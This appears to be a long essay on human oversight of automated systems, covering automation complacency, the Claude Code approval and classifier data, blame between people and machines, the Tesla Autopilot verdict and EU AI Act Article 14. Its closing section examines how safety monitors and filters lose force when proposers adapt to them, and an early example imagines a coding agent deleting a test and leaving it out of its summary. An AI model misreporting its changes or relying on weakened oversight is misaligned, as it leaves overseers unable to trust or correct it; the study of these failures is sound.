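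Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. So a person may come to know the machine better but understand the job less. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable since 1983, but the ironies remained.

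### Complacency, automation bias and reasonable trust

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring a machine too little. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions have three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less than they should, and performance suffers as a result.

Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a programmer approves a destructive command because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. For example, a programmer who reads only the agent's summary of its changes might not notice that the agent deleted a test if the summary doesn't mention it.

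The two overlap, since a person who rarely looks at the machine's proposals will also miss what the machine leaves out. But automation bias can affect even someone who looks at every proposal, if they give the machine's output too much weight.

Reasonable trust can lead to the same mistakes as complacency. A programmer who skims an agent's changes to a throwaway prototype will miss some errors, but may be right to spend the time elsewhere. Calling this complacency requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. Many experiments have no such standard, and researchers infer complacency from missed failures or slow responses. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real one is more complicated, because each decision depends on the case, the person's skills and the design of the tool.

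### Watching a machine that never varies

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

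*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the main experiment. The researchers told all 24 participants that the automation was not completely reliable. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved the pointers on four gauges away from normal positions. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

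For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these participants and 9 for the rest. For the second group, it alternated between catching 14 and 9 from block to block.

The constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups did about equally well in the first block, but the varying-reliability group did significantly better in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, it caught more than 80% of the automation's misses, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the whole job by hand, so the difference wasn't due to ability.

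The constant group did no better with the less reliable machine than with the more reliable one, even though seven misses in every block gave people far more practice than two. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that what matters is whether reliability is consistent, because people form an early opinion of a steady machine and stop questioning it. The groups were small, however, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites other work in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they worked by hand.

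A more reliable machine can therefore be part of a less reliable system. If the machine catches a share r of the malfunctions and the person catches a share d of the rest, together they catch

r + (1 − r) × d.

The varying machine caught 71.9% on average. If a person caught 80% of its misses, the two together would catch 94.4%. To match that total with the constant machine, which caught 87.5%, a person would have to catch 55% of its misses. People in the constant group evidently caught less than that, since person and machine together did better in the varying group.

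When monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the problem in the main experiment was competition for attention. It also makes the main experiment's result more relevant to ordinary work, where most people have other things to do besides watching a machine.

### What later research changed

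*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, identifies attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer won't necessarily prevent it.

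*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation tends to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. A company that measures only routine performance will notice the improvement long before it notices these problems.

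These averages may not apply everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on whether partly automated driving changes drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road.

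People can also trust a machine too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that users often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect and so react strongly to its errors. Some distrust is justified, because an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time may be worse than no aid.

### Checking after someone else

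Many organisations have two parties inspect the same work, assuming the second will catch what the first missed. This works less well if the second inspector relies on the first. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. In one experiment, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Those who went second and saw that their partner rarely made mistakes gradually checked less and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

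Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether the same happens when the first inspector is a robot. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student uncovered.

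Half of the students worked alone. The others received boards with red marks around the defects, after a staged inspection by a robot arm. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the experiment. In the last quarter, they missed 5 of the 24 defects.

| | Working alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number found of the 5 defects | 4.23 | 3.30 |
| Average number missed | 0.77 | 1.70 |

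The students who followed the robot missed more than twice as many of these defects. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in the time they spent or the area they uncovered during the first three quarters. Both uncovered about 90% of each board on average, and both said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite a similar finding about pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the aircraft's current mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong.

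If this explanation is right, time spent and pages opened are poor measures of how well someone has checked. A manager who reviewed every mouse movement in the second group would have found nothing wrong.

The evidence is not strong, however. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students also signed up for separately advertised studies, one on working with a robot and the other on visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start. The second check was still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and an average student raised the total to about 94, whereas students working alone found only about 80%.

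### Approving an AI agent's actions

Programmers who supervise coding agents now check the agents' proposals many times a day. The best data on this come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in how people interpret the data.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

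Anthropic interprets this as a change in method as users gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The second method would be sensible when mistakes are easy to reverse. It offers less protection against a command that deletes a database, because the user may notice only after it has run.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Only about a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they had never wanted.

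Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were sound, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject safe plans because they prefer a different approach.

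Measuring how well people check proposals requires knowing which proposals are bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

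Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. So these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check, even though they worked without the classifier and had no reason to rely on it.

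Real users might do better, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The testers who had seen the most requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so habit may explain only part of the decline. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the published results don't include how often this one blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Even so, these problems would have to distort the results a great deal for 13.6% to be consistent with effective supervision.

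Many users had already stopped checking. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a standing permission for certain commands, and most of these permissions let the agent run almost anything. In August, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for individual and team accounts. The classifier returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge a difficult case after not watching for a long time, much like Bainbridge's operators. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

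### When checking less is rational

Looking for errors that almost never happen wastes time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of monitoring, which assume that people look at a source of information more often when it is worth more to them and takes less effort to look at. On this view, a person who checks a reliable machine less is using their attention well.

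Let q be the probability that a proposal is bad, d the chance that a check would catch it, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c.

Suppose a programmer's time costs £60 an hour and reading a command properly takes 30 seconds, so each check costs 50p. A check catches 80% of bad commands, and an ordinary bad command causes £200 of damage. If a new agent makes such a mistake once in 100 commands, each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £200 = £1.60, so the programmer should read every command. If the agent makes one mistake in 1,000 commands, each check saves an average of only 16p, and reading 1,000 commands would cost £500 to save an average of £160. Checking breaks even at one mistake in 320 commands.

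A programmer who reads every command at first and gradually stops may therefore be responding correctly to the evidence. They would be complacent, in the sense of monitoring too little, only if they stopped before the error rate had fallen below this point.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The calculation requires q and L, which are hard to estimate from experience when the worst errors are rare. If the same agent also issues a disastrous command once in 50,000, at a cost of £100,000, the value of a check rises by 0.00002 × 0.8 × £100,000 = £1.60, to £1.76, so the programmer should go back to reading every command.

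But they are unlikely to learn this from experience. After 2,000 commands, they will have seen about two ordinary mistakes and, with 96% probability, no disaster. Disasters of this size justify checking even if they happen only once in 160,000 commands. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 480,000 commands without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, which is more than six years at 200 commands a day. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case of the same problem, in which operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

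The value of a check also depends on how many bad commands it catches. If the programmer catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the value falls from £1.76 to 30p, which is less than the check costs. An employer who orders people to check everything may therefore get checks that cost more than they are worth.

Checking selectively is usually better. If only one command in 50 can delete or publish anything, and all the disasters are among these, each of these commands has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous, and checking it is worth at least £80. The programmer can then ignore most commands and read these few slowly. They still have to recognise the danger, which Grigorev failed to do before losing the course platform's database. The students whose work was in it had no say in how carefully to check, and a reviewer who considers only their own losses will check too little.

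The calculation also assumes that the machine stays the same. Suppose an update raises the rate of ordinary mistakes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Reading every command is worthwhile again, but a programmer who now reads only one in 20 will catch a mistake this way only after an average of 2,500 commands. By then the agent will have made about 25 mistakes. Some of them will reveal the change, but only by causing visible damage.

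Parasuraman and colleagues tested a much more drastic change in the last 20 minutes of their 1992 experiment, when they switched the automation off but continued the task. The people who had worked with constant reliability started to catch more malfunctions, but they never reached the level of those who had worked with varying reliability. Bainbridge considered total failures like this one relatively easy to identify, whereas a coding agent that starts making ten times as many errors may still be right 99% of the time.

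One remedy is to give people some of the work back from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as a well-established way to prevent complacency, and its computer model of attention reproduces the effect. Another possible remedy is to plant known errors among the proposals, though Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raised its failure rate.

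A programmer can also treat each update as a new agent. Reading the first 300 commands after an update would cost £150. If the rate of mistakes had risen to 1 in 100, the programmer would have a 91% chance of catching at least one, compared with 21% if it had stayed at 1 in 1,000. But this works only if someone tells the programmer that the agent has changed.

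## How causal influence and blame are divided between people and machines

A reviewer who can refuse any proposal may still have little influence on what a machine does. If the reviewer approves almost everything, the machine's actions can be predicted from its proposals alone. Yet when one of those actions causes harm, the reviewer may take most of the blame. Engineers can roughly measure influence, while surveys and court cases show how people assign blame.

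### Measuring the person's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on information theory. Let Y be the machine's output, such as "target" or "not a target", and let Z be what the whole system does after the person has decided. They define the person's causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

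H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which measures how uncertain the outcome is for someone who doesn't know what the machine recommended:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is certain and 1 if it is equally likely to be yes or no. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's output. The ratio is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the machine's output doesn't resolve, and Douer and Meyer credit that share to the person.

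Suppose a machine says yes half the time, and a person follows it 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. The outcome is then yes half the time, so H(Z) = 1. Someone who knows the machine's answer still faces a 10% chance of an override, so

H(Z|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

and the person's responsibility is 0.47. If the person follows the machine 99% of the time, it falls to 0.08.

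The score is an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular accident. Douer and Meyer decided against using the degree of responsibility because it applies to one event whose details are already known. A designer needs to know how much influence an operator will have over many future events.

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator has some separate evidence about each object and makes the final decision. They assume that the operator knows how reliable the weapon is and makes the best use of both its classification and the separate evidence. The operator's responsibility depends mostly on whether the operator or the weapon is better at telling targets from non-targets. Douer and Meyer measure this ability by d′, the distance between the average reading for a target and the average for a non-target,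 in standard deviations.

If the weapon's d′ is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the operator's responsibility is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind. The operator's share also rises when their priorities differ from those of the weapon's designers. If the weapon's d′ is three times the operator's, an operator who shares the designers' priorities has a share below 10%, while one who demands much stronger or much weaker evidence before firing has 40% to 50%.

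A person can make the final decision on every shot and still have little influence. In this model, it also makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, but only because the model ignores time. A real operator with two seconds to object has much less control than one who must approve the shot before the weapon fires.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

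The model describes a perfectly rational operator. To see what people do, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short ones, which stood for sound products, or mostly long ones, which stood for defective products. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. Half of the students had an easier task because the two groups of rectangles overlapped less. Every student worked with two machines, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%.

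Douer and Meyer then applied their formula to the students' actual choices and asked the students how much they had contributed.

| Student | Machine | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
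| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row. These students should have let the light decide almost everything, but they overestimated their own ability. Their decisions were less accurate than the machine's, so they would have done better to copy the light every time.

In a second experiment, 30 students all did the harder task, and the gap was nearly the same, with measured responsibility at 43% and the model's prediction at 12%. These students also worked with a machine that was equally good at telling the products apart but showed red much more readily. It did so for 80% of the products, only about half of which were defective. The students relied on this machine far less, as the model predicted, and their measured responsibility rose to 85%.

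Across the six conditions in the two experiments, felt responsibility had a correlation of 0.94 with measured responsibility. But a further analysis suggested that the students' feelings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right. Few people who approve a machine's proposals at work get such quick feedback, so their sense of their own influence may be much less accurate.

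### What the score leaves out

Someone who ignores the machine and flips a coin scores 1, because knowing the machine's output doesn't help predict the decision. A conscientious inspector who studies each product and usually agrees with an accurate machine scores much lower. The measure therefore captures influence rather than care or skill, and it can miss influence too. Someone who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the machine's output predicts every decision.

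The score also depends on how much detail Y includes. Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 commands, 30 of which would delete important files, and a careful reviewer refuses exactly those 30. If Y records only that the agent proposed a command, it is the same every time and predicts nothing, so the reviewer's responsibility is 1. If Y records the full text of each command, it determines which ones the reviewer will refuse, so the reviewer's responsibility is 0, even though the reviewer did the same work. Douer and Meyer's general formula includes all the information the machine has, so it assigns no responsibility to a person who only uses the same information better.

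The formula also assumes a stationary system, one whose probabilities don't change over time, and people who adapt to a machine violate this assumption. Suppose the person in the first example overrides 10% of the machine's answers for a year and then, having grown used to it, only 1% the next year. The scores for the two years are 0.47 and 0.08. An analyst who pooled the data would get an override rate of 5.5% and a score of 0.31, which describes neither year. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes. That would reveal the decline in this example, but if the machine were also changing, it wouldn't show whether the person or the machine had caused the decline.

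### An operator with no influence

Blame doesn't always match causal influence. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory in Israel with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty, and an operator who trusts the reading ruins the milk by flushing the tank.

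The operator can climb up and look inside the tank, but this takes 15 minutes and costs an average of 750 shekels in lost production if the tank really is empty. Flushing a full tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Operators estimate that they can remember correctly whether a tank is full about 90% of the time. But the alarms are so reliable that even when the operator remembers the tank as full, there is a 99.775% chance that it is empty. The expected costs are then

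flush without looking: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

look first: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels.

The best policy is therefore to obey every alarm. Because the alarm then determines the action, the operator's responsibility is zero.

Douer and colleagues described a case to five employees in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor in the case had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. Of the five employees, the control-room operator thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the case fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar answers. The shift supervisor and the two managers argued that the operator should have consulted the supervisor in the case.

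Five people, each with a stake in the answer, can't establish a general tendency. In the laboratory, students rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own. The managers also have a point, because the calculation leaves out the cheap option of phoning. But the control room gets about 144 of these alarms a day, and only about one in 3,900 is false. Calling about every alarm would save about 1.30 shekels per call on average, while calling only when the operator remembered the tank as full would save about 11, which might be worthwhile. In this case, though, the supervisor had filled the tank, so the operator may have had no reason to doubt the alarm.

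### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall they never recovered from. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. But years of flying with automation had given them little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do, much as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

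The main reply to Elish's idea is that the person nearest the accident is sometimes at fault. The dairy operator followed the best available policy and had no realistic way to know that this alarm was false. The operator in the Tempe crash had stopped watching the road. Both operators' machines failed, but only the dairy operator had done the job properly. Elish's idea is still a good reason to ask what the person could have known and done.

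It also doesn't excuse Uber, whose decisions about staffing and braking made the operator's failure more likely and more dangerous. A court may be right to punish the operator and still leave those decisions unexamined.

### Who gets the blame when both drivers err

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) reports online surveys in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for invented crashes where a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could override the first. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, so some crashes involved a person supervising an automated car and others involved an automatic system supervising a person.

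In one kind of story, the primary driver was on a safe course, and the secondary driver (the corrector) took over and steered into the pedestrian. Only the corrector made a mistake, and people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine.

In the other kind of case, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. Both drivers made a mistake, and either could have prevented the death, as in the missed check. When a human and a machine shared control of the car, people blamed the machine less than the human.

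These results only partly support Elish. People were willing to blame a machine when it alone was at fault, but a human mistake seems to have drawn attention away from the machine's. This matters because harm usually gets past a human supervisor through a missed correction, which always involves two failures. Awad and colleagues concluded that jurors might be too lenient towards the makers of automated cars, and that governments may therefore need to set safety standards directly.

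However, a short story about "the machine" leaves out much of what a real jury hears. In court, the defendant is a company, and the jury may learn what its engineers knew and which safeguards they decided not to install.

### The responsibility gap

In Elish's cases the wrong person may take the blame, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried about cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator can predict, so neither has enough control to be responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that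 traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

Critics reply that people still control the decision to use an unpredictable machine. A company can foresee that a learning robot will sometimes do something unexpected, even if it can't foresee every action. It can test the robot, restrict where it works and limit how much it learns on the job. If the company takes none of these precautions, it is to blame for the resulting harm even though it didn't predict the particular accident.

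This reply closes much of the gap, but not all of it. Suppose the company and the operator both take every reasonable precaution, and the robot still hurts someone in a way nobody had thought of. The law can make the company compensate the victim regardless of fault, as it does for some dangerous activities. But having to pay doesn't make the company blameworthy, and in this case perhaps nobody is to blame.

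Douer and Meyer also use the term "responsibility gap", but for the difficulty of dividing causal influence between a person and a machine. Their measure addresses that difficulty, not Matthias's. If an operator's score is 0.08, the machine's output accounts for the other 92% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but no one can tell from the score which person should answer for the machine.

### A jury divides the fault

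American courts have begun to divide fault between drivers and the makers of automated cars. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), both the driver and the car had failed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida gives the fullest statement of the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. It limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it.

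The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

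McGee was therefore both a proposer, because he had chosen the speed, and a corrector who had stopped watching. The emergency brakes were a second corrector, and they didn't engage either. McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Juries don't publish their reasoning, but the arguments they heard give a good idea of it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said that the car should have had three features:

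- a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the arguments about where Autopilot worked and how it monitored drivers. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jury held the technology partly to blame for letting McGee look away and failing to warn that the road was ending.

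Whether Autopilot made a difference depends on what it is compared with. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee could have been looking for the phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, so having the system may have changed nothing. But with a version that could not be used on that road or that braked for the Tahoe, the victim might well have survived. The same ambiguity made it hard to judge the safety filter in the fatal swerve.

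Florida law allows the second comparison but judges a design by the technology available when the company made the car. The Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane might have made cars stop suddenly for hazards that weren't there. These are serious objections to the braking argument in particular, because one of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked in this crash.

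The argument about monitoring is stronger. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, including one earlier on the day of the crash. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. Its manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. A longer lockout would probably have required only technology that was common in 2019.

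The fault percentages determined only part of what Tesla owes. The jury set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and Tesla owes all of that. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jurors gave the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault but still penalised the company heavily, which doesn't fit the prediction that jurors would go easy on a car maker whose customer had also made a mistake.

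The same percentages could have left McGee with nothing if he had been the one injured. As Marquette University Law School points out, most states would award no damages to a driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% responsible. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were drivers, so a typical case may be much harder to win than this one.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing among other things that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. A rule that assigned all responsibility to whoever had the last clear chance to avoid the crash would support this argument, because the court's order says McGee was better placed than Tesla to do so in the final five seconds. But Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence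 "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

### What European law requires of overseers

A court divides the fault after someone has been hurt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets requirements for human oversight in advance. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

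- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks make sense because a second inspector who relies on the first may look less carefully. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

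These rules would help an operator who lacks the information or the power to intervene, but they don't require the operator to have a particular amount of influence or catch a particular share of the errors. The dairy operator could have met every item on the list and still scored zero. Awareness of over-reliance may not help much either, given the evidence that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Article 14 makes correction possible, but whether operators correct errors depends on how they behave after months with the same machine.

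The requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment agreed that year postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 wouldn't apply directly to a system like Autopilot, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle safety rules.

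## When adaptation weakens oversight

The people answerable for a system have oversight of it if they can see what its parts would do and can stop or change it. The word "would" matters, because a proposer and a corrector that work well together today may not stay together. Someone may switch off the filter, install a newer planner or give the reviewer twice as many commands to read. The argument that co-adaptation weakens oversight has four premises:

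1. Overseers learn about a system from the proposer's raw proposals, the corrector's changes and the joint results.
2. A proposer that trains behind a corrector may face little pressure on what it would do uncorrected.
3. A corrector that rarely meets bad proposals, or learns from only one proposer, may get worse at catching unusual ones.
4. Meanwhile, the joint results on familiar cases can stay good.

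If these claims are true, a good joint record doesn't show that either part would still work properly if the other failed or changed. Someone can accept this and still think most adapted systems are safe, but they will need evidence other than the joint record to tell which ones are.

### Knowledge that doesn't come from a track record

Overseers can sometimes prove what a corrector will do without watching it work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that uses a model of the environment and a safety rule to compute the risk of every action in every situation, then forbids those that are too risky. In a grid world with lava, agents trained with such a shield earned high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

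This is a good objection to the first premise, but only for the corrector. The calculation is only as accurate as the model of the environment, and it doesn't cover the proposer. This kind of shield makes the proposer harder to assess than most shields do, because it removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The log then contains no bad proposals or overrides, even if the agent would walk into the lava without the shield.

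### Has the proposer learned to be safe?

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested what agents learned when trained with a shield, using a game in which two snakes compete for apples. The shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. But every 10,000 training steps, the researchers also ran each agent through 1,000 games without a shield, and in those games the agents trained without a shield were better at avoiding collisions. This was true even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked.

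Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that dependence on a filter is not a problem if the filter stays in use, and the perfect-filter theorem supports them. This is a fair defence of the system as installed, but the argument about oversight concerns what happens when the filter fails or someone replaces it.

The other reply is that some proposers do become safe. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, policies learned to imitate their filter. With the filter off, those that could see only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs. In 17 of 18 unfiltered flights with small real drones, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

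So training behind a filter needn't leave a proposer unsafe. But the same experiments included another method that trained with the same filter and penalised the filter's interventions. The researchers could tell this method apart from the distilled policy because they tested both with the filter off. With three robots and two obstacles, the other method's robots reached 99.3% of their goals but collided in 22.7% of runs, while the distilled policy reached every goal without a collision.

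### Does the corrector stay good at its job?

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in a simulated baggage search rose fourfold when researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. A better proposer creates the same conditions for a human corrector by making bad proposals rarer.

An AI reviewer can also check too little if it expects few errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a language model check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, and Lijo says the result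 shows nothing directly about people.

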